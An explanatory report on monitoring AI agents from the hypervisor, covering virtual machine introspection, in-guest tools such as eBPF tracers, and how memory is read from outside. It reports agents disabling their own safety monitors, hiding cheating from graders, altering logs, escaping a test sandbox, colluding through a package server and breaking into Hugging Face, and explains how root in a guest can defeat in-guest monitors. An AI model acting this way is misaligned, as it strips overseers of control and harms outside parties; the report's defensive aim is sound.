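# Monitoring AI systems from the hypervisor, outside the guest operating system

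## What is out-of-guest monitoring, and which parts of an AI system does it reach?

Out-of-guest monitoring means observing a virtual machine from outside, whether from the software layer that runs it, a second virtual machine on the same computer, or separate hardware. Security researchers developed it in the early 2000s to catch intruders who had taken over an operating system and could keep any monitor installed in it from detecting them. It matters for AI because many developers now give an AI agent (a language model that issues commands and acts on the results) a virtual machine to run those commands in. How much an outside observer learns about the agent depends on how much of the agent runs in that machine, which varies between developers.

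### Programs, kernels and virtual machines

A processor runs software at different levels of privilege. User programs, such as a browser or a Python script, run at a low level. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a high level, and only the kernel may control devices and decide which memory each program can use. On Intel and AMD's x86 processors, these levels are called rings, with the kernel in ring 0 and user programs in ring 3. If a program in ring 3 attempts a privileged instruction, the processor blocks the instruction and hands control to the kernel.

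To open a file, start another program or send data over the network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The program puts a number for the request into a processor register, along with arguments such as the address of the file's name, and executes a special instruction. The processor switches to ring 0 and jumps to an entry point that the kernel set earlier. The kernel checks the request, carries it out and returns a result. Almost everything a program does outside its own memory requires a system call, which is why much security monitoring consists of recording these calls. Calculation within the program's own memory doesn't require one, so this kind of monitoring doesn't record it.

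The kernel controls which physical memory each program uses. Programs use virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps page tables that map these to physical addresses, usually in blocks of four kilobytes. Two programs can both use address 1000 without touching each other's data because their page tables map it to different physical addresses.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer closely enough to run an ordinary operating system. The physical computer is the host. The virtual machine, together with the operating system and programs in it, is the guest. The hypervisor (older papers write "virtual machine monitor") is the software layer that runs guests and controls their access to processor, memory and devices. *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015) traces the idea to the mainframes of the 1960s. It distinguishes type 1 hypervisors, such as Xen and Microsoft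 Hyper-V, which run directly on the hardware, from type 2 hypervisors, such as VirtualBox and KVM, which run within a conventional operating system. A monitor that relies on a type 2 hypervisor therefore also relies on the host operating system.

Most guest code runs directly on the real processor, at close to full speed. Intel and AMD added a restricted processor mode for this in 2005 and 2006. The guest's kernel runs in ring 0 of the restricted mode, as it would on a physical machine, while the hypervisor runs in a separate mode that controls the guest. The hypervisor chooses in advance many of the events that should interrupt the guest. When one occurs, the processor saves the guest's state and switches to the hypervisor, which is called a VM exit. The hypervisor handles the event, for example by emulating a disk that the guest tried to use, and then resumes the guest. An ordinary system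 call causes no VM exit by default, because it only passes from the guest's programs to the guest's kernel, so a monitor needs an extra mechanism to record system calls from outside the guest.

The hypervisor controls memory through second-level page tables. The guest's kernel still keeps its own page tables, but the "physical" addresses in them are not real ones, and a further set of tables that only the hypervisor can edit maps them to real memory:

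guest virtual address → guest physical address → real physical address

The guest's kernel controls the first step, and the hypervisor controls the second. For example, the guest's tables might map a program's address to page 5, and the second-level tables might map that guest's page 5 to page 9,120 of real memory. Another guest's page 5 might map to a different page. Each second-level entry also sets permissions to read, write and execute. If the hypervisor withdraws write permission for a page, the guest's next attempt to write there causes a VM exit, even if the guest's own tables allow the write. Intel's processors have had these second-level tables since 2008. Earlier hypervisors achieved a similar effect more slowly in software by maintaining "shadow" copies of the guest's tables.

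### Looking into a guest from outside

The mechanisms a hypervisor needs to run guests also let whoever controls it look inside them. Virtual machine introspection (VMI) means working out what a guest is doing from its memory, processor state and events, observed from outside.

The name comes from a 2003 paper by Garfinkel and Rosenblum, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. A detector on the watched computer could see its processes and files well, but an intruder who took over the computer could disable the detector or feed it false data. A detector on the network survived the break-in but saw only traffic. Garfinkel and Rosenblum moved the detector out of the watched machine while keeping most of its view of the machine. Their design relied on three properties of hypervisors: isolation (guest software cannot alter software outside the guest), inspection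 (the hypervisor can read all the guest's memory, registers and device state) and interposition (the hypervisor can intercept selected operations). Their prototype, Livewire, combined a modified VMware Workstation with a tool for analysing Linux crash dumps and six short policy modules in Python. Four of the modules checked the guest periodically. One of these compared the processes visible in the guest's memory with those reported by the guest's own `ps` command, and treated any mismatch as a sign of tampering. The other two modules waited for events; one made the kernel's code read-only from outside and halted the guest if anything tried to change it.

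Later work kept the division between periodic and event-driven checks and inherited Livewire's main difficulty, the semantic gap. The monitor has to reconstruct processes, files and connections from the bytes and register values the hypervisor provides. *RealmEye* (2026), which concerns introspection on Arm processors, describes LibVMI as the de facto open-source framework for doing this. It also notes a limit that did not exist in 2003: conventional introspection does not work on "confidential" virtual machines, because the processor prevents the hypervisor from reading the guest.

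Out-of-guest monitoring is broader than introspection, because an observer can also record what crosses the guest's boundary without reading the guest's memory. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) is such a recorder for AI agents. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, and the only ways out are a few channels to a program on the host. That program gets a signed decision for each command someone starts from the host and each outbound connection. If one of those commands starts other programs inside the guest, Tracekit Box records them only when they use one of the channels. Introspection could in principle capture the rest of their activity, but it would require interpreting raw memory.

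### The parts of an AI agent

An agent has three parts, which can run on three different computers. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and it usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The tools let the agent act, and are most often a shell for running commands and functions for editing files. The harness is the program that carries out the model's tool calls and passes text between the model and the tools.

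When a user asks an AI system to fix a failing test, for example, the harness sends the model the request and a description of the tools. The model returns text that includes a tool call, such as a command that runs the test suite. The harness recognises the call, has the shell run the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call. The model executes nothing itself, so its text has effects only when the harness acts on it.

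Developers' documentation divides agents in much the same way. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness, which handles the agent loop, model calls and approvals, from "compute", where commands run and files change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds a "session", an append-only log of everything that happened, which is kept outside the harness so that the log survives if the harness crashes.

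Both companies use the word "sandbox" for the place where commands run. A sandbox may be a virtual machine or a container, which is a group of processes that have a restricted view of a computer and share its kernel with everything else running on it. A container has no hypervisor of its own, so monitoring from the hypervisor applies to it only if it runs inside a virtual machine.

### Three arrangements

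A tools-only guest runs the agent's commands, while the harness and model run elsewhere. An outside observer could reach every process those commands start, including its files, memory and network traffic, but only the part of the model's text that the harness sends into the guest. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) calls this "sandbox as tool" and names network delay on each call as its main drawback. Anthropic adopted the same split after first putting everything in one container. With that earlier design, a container failure ended the session, and code the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. The split also cut the median wait for a session's first output by roughly 60 percent, because the model could start without waiting for a container.

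In a harness-in-guest arrangement, the harness and tools run in the same guest, and the harness calls the model over the network. Here the observer could also reach the harness's memory, which holds the conversation (instructions, tool results and the model's replies) in readable form before it is encrypted for the network. Chase points out that this arrangement mirrors how developers work on their own machines, and that it normally puts the key for calling the model inside the sandbox. Tracekit Box keeps the key out of the guest by storing only a placeholder there, which a proxy on the host replaces with the real key in outgoing requests.

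In the third arrangement, model-in-guest, the model itself runs in the guest, usually on attached GPUs. An observer could then reach the serving software and any prompts, outputs and model weights that pass through the guest's main memory, but reading main memory does not cover the GPU's own memory. A company that runs a model with downloadable weights on a rented GPU virtual machine uses this arrangement. The commercial agents in this section instead call a model that runs elsewhere, so no hypervisor beneath the guest can observe the model's internal computation.

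The first two arrangements are both still in use, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has switched between them. InfoQ (2026) reports that the original version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and that Anthropic later moved the agent loop out to the user's computer for reliability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run in the cloud by default, where the loop and code execution share one temporary sandbox. The remaining local sessions keep the loop on the device and run code in a virtual machine. An outside monitor would therefore get a different view of the same product depending on where the session runs.

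### Where a monitor can stand

*SoK*, a survey of introspection research by Jain, Baig and colleagues, lists four places to put a monitor: the guest, the hypervisor, a sibling virtual machine and the hardware. For AI agents, it helps to divide the guest into smaller parts and add the harness, which makes seven places in total.

- The harness. A monitor here sees the conversation and each tool call in the form the model wrote it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of this kind, covering every model call, tool call and result. If the model runs a script, the log holds the command and its output but not what the script did in between.
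- A program in the guest. Antivirus software and logging services work this way. The kernel hands them ready-made lists of processes and files, and Bauman and colleagues count this richness, together with speed, as the main advantage of monitoring from within.
- The guest's kernel. Code here can record each system call as it happens, with the name of the program that made it. Anyone who gains control of the kernel can also change that code.
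- A separate kernel written as an ordinary program. The best-known example is gVisor, which intercepts a sandboxed program's system calls and handles them itself, so a monitor in it receives the calls already in readable form. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic uses gVisor for Claude.ai and a full virtual machine for Cowork.
- The hypervisor. From here a monitor can read memory and registers, set VM exits on chosen events and watch the virtual disk and network card.
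- A sibling virtual machine. The hypervisor gives a second guest access to the first one's memory, and the complicated analysis runs there. *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* (2025) uses this layout to watch files in containers and to block malicious access. The separation has a safety rationale that Garfinkel and Rosenblum had already given: an attacker who compromises the analysis software should not thereby gain the hypervisor.
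- A data processing unit, or DPU. This is a network card with its own processors and software, separate from the host's main processor. It can record the traffic that passes through it even if the host's own software has failed. Reading a guest's memory from separate hardware is harder, since, as Bauman and colleagues observe, the device must first get past the hypervisor's layer of address translation.

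This report counts only the hypervisor, the sibling virtual machine and the DPU as out-of-guest positions. A harness on another computer is physically outside a tools-only guest, but the only information it receives about the guest is tool output.

Ordinary security software on the host does not fill any of these positions either. Many companies install endpoint detection tools, which monitor the programs on employees' computers. Anthropic tells Cowork's administrators that these tools cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, even though it runs on the same laptop, because its isolation shuts them out by design. When an agent's commands run in a guest, somebody has to build monitoring from the hypervisor separately.

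## Why not keep the monitor inside the sandbox?

Monitors inside the guest are easier to install than monitors in the hypervisor, and they show much more clearly what an agent was trying to do. But each one relies on guest software to keep working correctly, and an agent with enough control over the guest can change that software. How much this matters depends on which software the monitor relies on and what permissions the agent has.

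### The harness transcript

The harness already handles every message between the model and its tools, so logging them adds almost no overhead. The transcript often includes the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. No other record gives the reason for an action in words. If an agent deletes a folder, a system log records the deletion, while the transcript may show that the agent thought the folder was left over from its own tests.

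Developers already search these records for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) describes how the company's most powerful models read the reasoning of coding agents that its staff use. When OpenAI reviewed runs in which models had tried to hide cheating from an automated grader, it found that the models had written quite openly about these attempts in their chain of thought. This openness may not last. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* (2026), the company has acknowledged that the chain of thought of its newer model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

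A transcript is a full account of an agent's work only if everything important passed through the harness. A single command can start a script that runs for an hour, and the script's own actions don't pass through the harness. Any printed output that reaches the transcript comes from the guest, so an altered program can print something false.

The log also has to stay out of the agent's reach. When the harness runs inside the guest, the agent's commands run next to the program that writes the log, possibly under the same user account. Developers can protect the log without a hypervisor. The model needs the conversation to reply, so a copy always reaches the service that runs the model, and a transcript kept there is hard to tamper with. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's monitoring of Codex, its coding agent, runs in that service, where the agent can't get at it.

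### Security programs installed in the guest

The traditional way to record what a script does is to install a security program in the guest, which gets lists of running processes and open files from the kernel. On Linux, the audit system can also record system calls. For each call that the administrator has selected, the kernel passes a record to an ordinary program, auditd, which writes it to disk. Switching and copying data between the kernel and an ordinary program takes time, as Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Warden*, and the audit system may not keep up when there are many calls to record.

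These programs work only if the kernel gives them accurate information and nobody with administrator rights switches them off. An agent might switch one off without meaning to hide anything. For example, an agent asked to find out why a machine is slow might reasonably try stopping a busy logging service. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents weakened or disabled monitoring during internal coding jobs that October, and that the company did not yet know whether they were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's agent monitoring in July and August 2026 and found weaknesses. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026), they advised the company to isolate the monitoring system better from the agents.

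### Tracing inside the kernel with eBPF

Newer tools for Linux move the recording into the kernel, using eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs there without modifying the kernel. A sufficiently privileged user submits the program. A part of the kernel called the verifier rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will touch only memory it may use. The user then attaches the program to a hook, a chosen point in the code of the kernel or of an ordinary program. Each time a processor reaches that point, the eBPF program runs, and it can store a value or send a record to a monitoring program outside the kernel.

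The eBPF program can discard irrelevant events inside the kernel, so the system doesn't spend time copying them out. Like the audit system, it records events as they happen, so it can catch a process that runs for only a few milliseconds. A monitor that checks the process list every second would usually miss it.

It is hard to infer an agent's purpose from kernel events alone. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that an agent writing a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent writing malicious code can produce much the same events. They also call this a semantic gap, but it differs from the one in introspection because AgentSight starts with processes and files and has to infer what the agent meant to do.

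AgentSight collects two streams of data on the same machine. One set of eBPF hooks sits on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in common libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies each message the agent sends to the model just before encryption and each reply just after decryption, so AgentSight needs neither the keys nor any change to the agent. The other set records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

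AgentSight then links the two streams using three clues:

- Process lineage. It builds a family tree of processes, so that it can trace an action by a grandchild process back to the agent.
- Timing. It associates an action with a model reply if the action follows within a short window, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text. If a reply contains a file name, web address or command and a system call soon uses the same one, it links them.

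It passes the combined trace to a second language model, which has instructions to act as a security analyst and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

In the first of three trials, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, disguised as a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified this as an attack with high confidence because the actions didn't fit the stated task. In the second trial, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop and its cause. The third trial followed six coding agents working on one project. Its 3,153 merged events showed that agents sometimes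 delayed each other by competing for locked files.

These trials show that the method can work, but not how often, because the paper reports only one attack and gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary work. AgentSight also needs the model traffic to pass through the machine it's installed on, as it does with harness-in-guest. In a tools-only guest, the conversation takes place elsewhere, so AgentSight would have only its second stream.

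### Actions that outlast the agent

Suppose an agent writes a file and finishes, and an hour later an unrelated program reads the file and acts on it. That program isn't a descendant of the agent, and an hour is far outside a half-second window. Two systems from 2026 address this case by marking files as well as processes.

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, uses a single mark meaning "influenced by the agent" and four rules for spreading it. A child process inherits its parent's mark. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a marked child exits, its parent becomes marked. A file keeps its mark when it is renamed.

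In the paper's notation, τ is a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each process and file. Each event has a matrix C, which is all zeros except for a single one in the row of the source and the column of the destination:

τ(next) = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

Here ∨ means "or", and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of "times" and "or" in place of "plus". If a marked script writes to a file, C has a one in the script's row and the file's column. Multiplying τ by C then gives a one for the file, and the "or" adds it to the existing marks.

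Cui and colleagues tested the rules on a staged chain of events. An agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a separate monitoring script on the same machine later read the file. Langfuse, a product that logs what an agent application reports about its own steps, recorded nothing about the monitoring script, because nobody had set that script up to report to it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on both an x86 and an Arm machine. Cui and colleagues had designed the rules to catch this chain, so the result is better evidence that the tool works reliably than that it catches other chains. They acknowledge that the tool misses some other ways of reading and writing files, and that the fourth rule can mark a parent that never used its child's output.

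*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of marking with AgentSight's interception of model traffic. It gives each new prompt its own number, which spreads through processes, files and network connections, so an analyst can trace a later action to a particular exchange with the model. If a process that already carries a number sends an independent new prompt, AgentLoupe assigns a new number and records a link to the old one. Otherwise the numbers would merge, and most of the machine would eventually carry the same one.

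In one trial, an agent installed an hourly job. The system's own scheduler later ran the job, which opened a connection to an attacker. In another, one session planted an instruction in a file, and a later session obeyed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks back to their origin. Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight could not have done so. They infer this from AgentSight's design, and the inference is convincing enough, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. They also leave for later a measurement of how often their labels spread too far or not far enough.

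Both teams timed their tools on similar coding tasks:

| Extra running time | AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and describing a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing a script | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's overhead averages 2.9 percent in both papers, but the individual figures deserve little weight. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with the tool and three times without, and Bao and colleagues ran each five times. An agent spends much of its running time waiting for the model, and that wait varies from run to run. In one of Bao and colleagues' comparisons, compiling took 0.1 percent less time with part of the monitoring switched on than with none. Agent-Warden's overhead, averaged over 90 rounds of an artificial workload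 that created processes and handled files, was 0.2 to 1.1 percent on x86 and 3.5 percent on Arm. It was tested on physical machines to exclude interference from virtualization, so its overhead may differ in a guest. Overhead below ten percent still looks realistic for this kind of monitoring.

### When the agent has administrator rights

Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries where AgentSight observes "tamper-proof". Cui and colleagues more carefully assume that the kernel is "initially trusted" and that a hijacked agent "has not yet gained kernel-level privileges". They also trust the privileged program that loads their monitor.

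This assumption is reasonable for an agent with an ordinary user account, because the agent would have to find a flaw in the kernel or another privileged program to break it. It can also be reasonable for an agent that has administrator rights only inside a container, provided that the monitor runs outside the container and the operator has not given the agent permission to load kernel code or control eBPF.

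A monitor inside the sandbox is much weaker if the agent is root, the Linux administrator, in the whole guest. Developers often allow this with good reason, because agents often need to install software and start services. But on an ordinarily configured system, root can stop the monitoring program, detach its hooks and load new code into the kernel. Linux has settings that restrict some of these powers, but they make the machine less useful to the agent.

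The words "initially" and "not yet" also matter, because an agent's rights can grow during a run. OpenAI ran some cybersecurity tests in containers in July 2026, and its report on what followed states that on 9 July two agents separately obtained root access on the virtual machine beneath their test sandbox. A monitor in that machine's kernel could have met the assumption at the start of the day but not by the end. Sending records to another computer as they arise limits the damage, since records sent before the takeover remain good evidence and a sudden stop in them is a warning sign. A monitor in the hypervisor doesn't depend in this way on who has root access in the guest.

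In-guest monitoring is still a reasonable choice. A developer can install it on a rented cloud machine, where the hypervisor belongs to someone else, and it records file names, commands and even the model's stated reasons without having to reconstruct them from the guest's memory. Most problems with agents today, such as mistakes, loops and hidden prompts, don't involve an attack on the kernel. I expect a developer with no monitoring to gain more from in-guest tools than from introspection.

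### Records and attention: the July 2026 incident

The best-documented case so far of agents acting outside their sandbox came from tests in July 2026 that measured whether models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Some agents got out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Enough evidence survived for OpenAI to later reconstruct the events to the minute, and people had noticed some of that evidence well before the break-in.

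The earliest relevant entry in OpenAI's timeline is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a file, and the server gradually became a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to one of the tests and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The server failed on 4 July. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and preserved its storage, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident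 response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's access rights, and about five and a half hours later responders began to stop the tests. They linked the tests to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

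The alerts came from network activity, a failed server and access requests. None came from the transcripts, although they contained the agents' reasoning. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents rather than research runs like these. The company has since extended the monitoring and says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

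Some models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated grader, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors used. This supports keeping logs where the agent can't write to them. It's weaker evidence that no logs were changed, because a successful change would be harder to find.

The records were hard to read even after the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate, and that they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A hypervisor monitor would have given them records that an agent with root could not easily have altered, but it would also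 have produced far more material, most of it harder to interpret than a transcript.

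## How does a hypervisor read and interpret a guest's memory?

A guest's memory appears to the hypervisor as a long row of numbered bytes. A guest with 8 gigabytes has more than eight billion of them, and nothing marks which ones belong to a file name, a password or the list of running programs. The guest's kernel can find these things because the layout is compiled into its code, but a monitor outside the guest has to get the layout from another source.

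Suppose an agent has started a Python script that has one file and one network connection open. To find these from outside the guest, a monitor needs a copy of memory that doesn't change while it reads, a way to translate the guest's addresses, and a known starting point in the kernel. From that starting point, it can follow pointers (stored addresses) to the process, the file and the connection.

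### Getting a consistent copy

A memory snapshot is a copy of a guest's memory at one moment, taken from outside the guest. In the simplest method, the hypervisor pauses the guest's virtual processors, copies the memory and registers, and restarts the processors.

If the guest kept running while the monitor copied its memory, the copy would mix data from different moments. For example, the monitor might copy the process list first. If a process then ended and the kernel reused its memory before the monitor copied that memory, the finished copy would have a list entry that points to unrelated data. *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025) counts such errors by tracking 17 important kernel structures during a copy. These structures describe processes, open files and network connections, which are the records a monitor most needs. They are especially prone to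 these errors because the kernel changes them often.

A full pause gets longer as memory grows. Copy-on-write avoids most of it by using the hypervisor's control of the second-level page tables:

1. The hypervisor pauses the guest, saves its registers and withdraws write permission from every page of its memory.
2. It resumes the guest, and a background program starts copying pages.
3. If the guest writes to a page that the background program hasn't copied yet, the write causes a VM exit. The hypervisor saves the old contents, restores write permission and lets the write proceed.
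4. When every page has a saved copy, the snapshot shows the memory exactly as it was in step 1.

The guest stops briefly at the start and again for each of these first writes. Hypervisors can also take a snapshot with the method they use to move running guests between computers. The hypervisor copies memory while the guest runs, tracks the pages that change, and copies those again until only a few are left. It then pauses the guest to copy the rest, so the snapshot shows memory as it was at the end of the copying period rather than the start.

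Some AI developers already save agents' machines in this way for other purposes. *OS-Wizard* (2026), which concerns agents that operate desktop software, describes checkpoints that let a machine return to an earlier state. Each checkpoint pairs a disk image with a file of the guest's memory, processor state and device state, so that the disk and memory match. The developers couldn't reliably restore the state of the virtual graphics card, so they ran the guest without one, which put the contents of the screen in ordinary guest memory. A monitoring system with access to such a checkpoint could therefore recover what the agent's screen showed and which programs were running.

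Even an exact copy of a guest's memory can be inconsistent if the monitor takes it while the kernel is partway through a change. Adding a process to a list, for example, takes several writes, and the list is inconsistent until the last one. Jain and colleagues describe two remedies. The monitor can check again later and treat an inconsistency as suspicious only if it persists, or it can take snapshots only when no virtual processor is running kernel code.

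### Translating an address

The pointers in a guest's memory are mostly guest virtual addresses, so the monitor has to translate them to find the bytes they refer to. It does this using the guest's page tables, which are also in guest memory. To read each page table, the monitor first has to look up its real location in the second-level tables.

Take a 32-bit guest, whose page tables have two levels, and the virtual address 8,409,188. A page has 4,096 bytes and a table has 1,024 entries of four bytes each, so one entry in the top table covers 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 bytes. The address splits into three parts:

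8,409,188 = (2 × 4,194,304) + (5 × 4,096) + 100

Counting from zero, this means entry 2 of the top table, entry 5 of the lower table and byte 100 of the final page. A processor register called CR3 holds the location of the running process's top table, which is guest page 300 in this example.

| What the monitor reads | Guest page | Real page, from the second-level tables | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
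| Entry 2 of the top table | 300 | 7,412 | The lower table is in guest page 41 |
| Entry 5 of the lower table | 41 | 2,050 | The data is in guest page 880 |
| Byte 100 of the data | 880 | 6,003 | The byte it wanted |

The byte's real address is 6,003 × 4,096 + 100 = 24,588,388. A 64-bit guest usually has four levels of tables instead of two, but the method is the same. If an entry is marked "not present", the translation stops. The kernel may have moved that page to disk, in which case the memory snapshot doesn't contain it.

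Many hypervisors can present the guest's physical memory as one continuous file or region, in which guest page 300 comes right after guest page 299, so monitoring programs seldom have to look up the second-level tables themselves. VMwatcher, the prototype in Jiang, Wang and Xu's *Stealthy Malware Detection and Monitoring through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* (2010), reads guest memory through such files on VMware and through a library function on Xen. It reconstructs the guest's processes, files and kernel modules from outside.

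CR3 holds the location of the top table only for the process currently running on that processor. To read another process's memory, VMwatcher gets the location of that process's top table from the kernel's record of the process. The kernel's memory is easier to read because it is at the same virtual addresses in every process. On the 32-bit Linux systems that Jiang and colleagues describe, it starts at virtual address 3,221,225,472 (three gigabytes), which corresponds to guest physical address 0, so the monitor can convert a virtual address in this region to a guest physical address by subtracting three gigabytes.

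### Finding a starting point in the kernel

The monitor can now read any address, but it still needs a starting address. Compiling a kernel produces a list of its symbols (the names of its functions and global variables) with an address for each. On Linux this list is the file System.map, which includes `init_task`, the record at the head of the process list. The Windows equivalent of `init_task` is `PsActiveProcessHead`, according to *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (2023).

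Fixed addresses also help attackers, so modern kernels load at a random location each time the machine starts. Windows has done this since 2007, and Linux has supported it since 2014. The kernel's code and global variables all move by the same distance, so a monitor that finds one item can calculate the others' addresses. If System.map gives an item's address as 1,000,000 and the monitor finds it at 6,000,000, it adds 5,000,000 to the other addresses in the file.

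It is hard to choose an item that the monitor can recognize reliably. *Derandomizing Kernel Address Space Layout for Memory Introspection and Forensics* (Gu and Lin, 2016) examined the method used by Volatility, a widely used framework for analysing memory snapshots. On Windows, Volatility searched for a marker of 10 to 14 bytes at the start of a block of debugging information. Gu and Lin found that they could change the marker without crashing the kernel, so software in the guest could change it to mislead the monitor.

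Kernel code seems a better choice, but the code in memory differs from the code in the file. While loading, a Linux kernel replaces some instructions with faster ones that the processor supports. It can also add or remove locking instructions as the number of active processors changes, and insert calls to a tracing function when someone switches tracing on, so a search for the exact bytes in the file may find nothing. Gu and Lin designed four kinds of signature from kernel code and read-only data, and tested them on 20 Linux kernels.

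A monitor attached to a live guest can often avoid this search, because the hypervisor can read the processor register that holds the address of the kernel's system-call entry point. Subtracting the entry point's address in System.map from this address gives the shift.

### Walking the process list

Linux keeps a record called a `task_struct` for each process. Its fields include the process number, the program's name and a pointer to the next record. The kernel's structure definitions give each field's distance from the start of the record.

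This example uses round numbers instead of real ones. The pointer is at byte 200, the process number at byte 300 and the name at byte 400. The monitor has found `init_task` at address 10,000.

| Start of record | Process number (byte 300) | Name (byte 400) | Pointer to next (byte 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | swapper | 50,200 |
| 50,000 | 1 | systemd | 34,200 |
| 34,000 | 812 | python3 | 10,200 |

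Each pointer leads to the pointer field of the next record, so the monitor subtracts 200 to find the start of that record. From `init_task` it gets 50,200, subtracts 200 and reads the record at 50,000. That record leads it to 34,000, where it finds the agent's Python script. The last pointer leads back to 10,000, which marks the end of the list.

The monitor can find more information about process 812 by following pointers in its record. One pointer leads to a description of the process's memory, which gives the virtual address of its command line. The monitor translates that address with the process's own page tables and can then read the command line, for instance `python3 analyse.py --all`.

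Another pointer leads to the process's table of open files. Each entry points to a record of an open file, which points to a directory entry containing the file's name and a pointer to the parent directory. If the monitor reads `results.csv`, then `agent`, then `home`, it can put together the path `/home/agent/results.csv`. On Linux, network connections also have entries in this table. Their pointers lead to a socket record, which contains the addresses and port numbers at both ends.

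Introspection tools have recovered this kind of information from the beginning. Bauman and colleagues explain that Livewire, the 2003 prototype, listed processes and open files using existing commands in its crash-dump tool. The tool already had the structure definitions because the researchers' kernel included debugging information.

### The size of the semantic gap

In the example, the monitor needed only the numbers 200, 300 and 400 to bridge the semantic gap between raw bytes and a list of processes. If a kernel update added an eight-byte field near the start of the record, all three numbers would be wrong, and the monitor would read nonsense or, worse, plausible but incorrect data.

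Real kernels have far more data structures to describe. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 objects of 231 types in the core of one running Linux kernel. A single `task_struct` in Linux 3.10 has more than 50 fields, many of them pointers to other structures. A monitor can list processes using only some of these structures, but it needs most of them to check whether anything in the kernel has changed improperly.

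Researchers have found several ways to get this knowledge, and the simplest, working out the structures by hand, has been the most popular. Bauman and colleagues examined 64 out-of-guest monitoring systems published between 2003 and 2014 and found that 33 relied on this method. Another 12 avoided the problem by having a component inside the guest report to the monitor, which gives up some of the protection gained by moving the monitor outside.

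### Written definitions and Volatility

Early tools contained definitions that experts had written for particular kernels. Volatility turned this approach into a general framework that analysts can extend with their own modules. Its modules can list processes, network connections, loaded libraries and kernel modules, and extract the memory of a chosen process. Some introspection systems take definitions from Volatility. For example, the container monitor in *A High-performance Real-time Container File Monitoring Approach Based on Virtual Machine Introspection* gets its structure offsets this way and uses them with two register values to identify the program opening a file.

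Handwritten definitions of kernel data structures are hard to keep up to date because a new kernel version, a fix or a different compiler can move a field. Jain and colleagues note that a new Linux version appears every two to three months and that fixes for older versions come even more often.

Debugging information removes much of this work. When developers compile a kernel, they can have the compiler record the position of every field. The program dwarf2json converts this record into a file that the current version of Volatility can read. The file has to match the kernel exactly. *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* (2026) reports that on Android even small changes in kernel configuration moved fields, so the researchers had to create a file from the same kernel build they were examining. For Windows, Volatility found the information it needed automatically.

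This requirement is a serious problem for an investigator who seizes an unknown computer. It should matter much less to a company that monitors its own agents, because the company normally chooses the guest's kernel and can save the debugging information when it builds the guest's disk image. The company would need new debugging information only if someone replaced the kernel, and it can prevent that by having the hypervisor load a fixed kernel from outside the guest.

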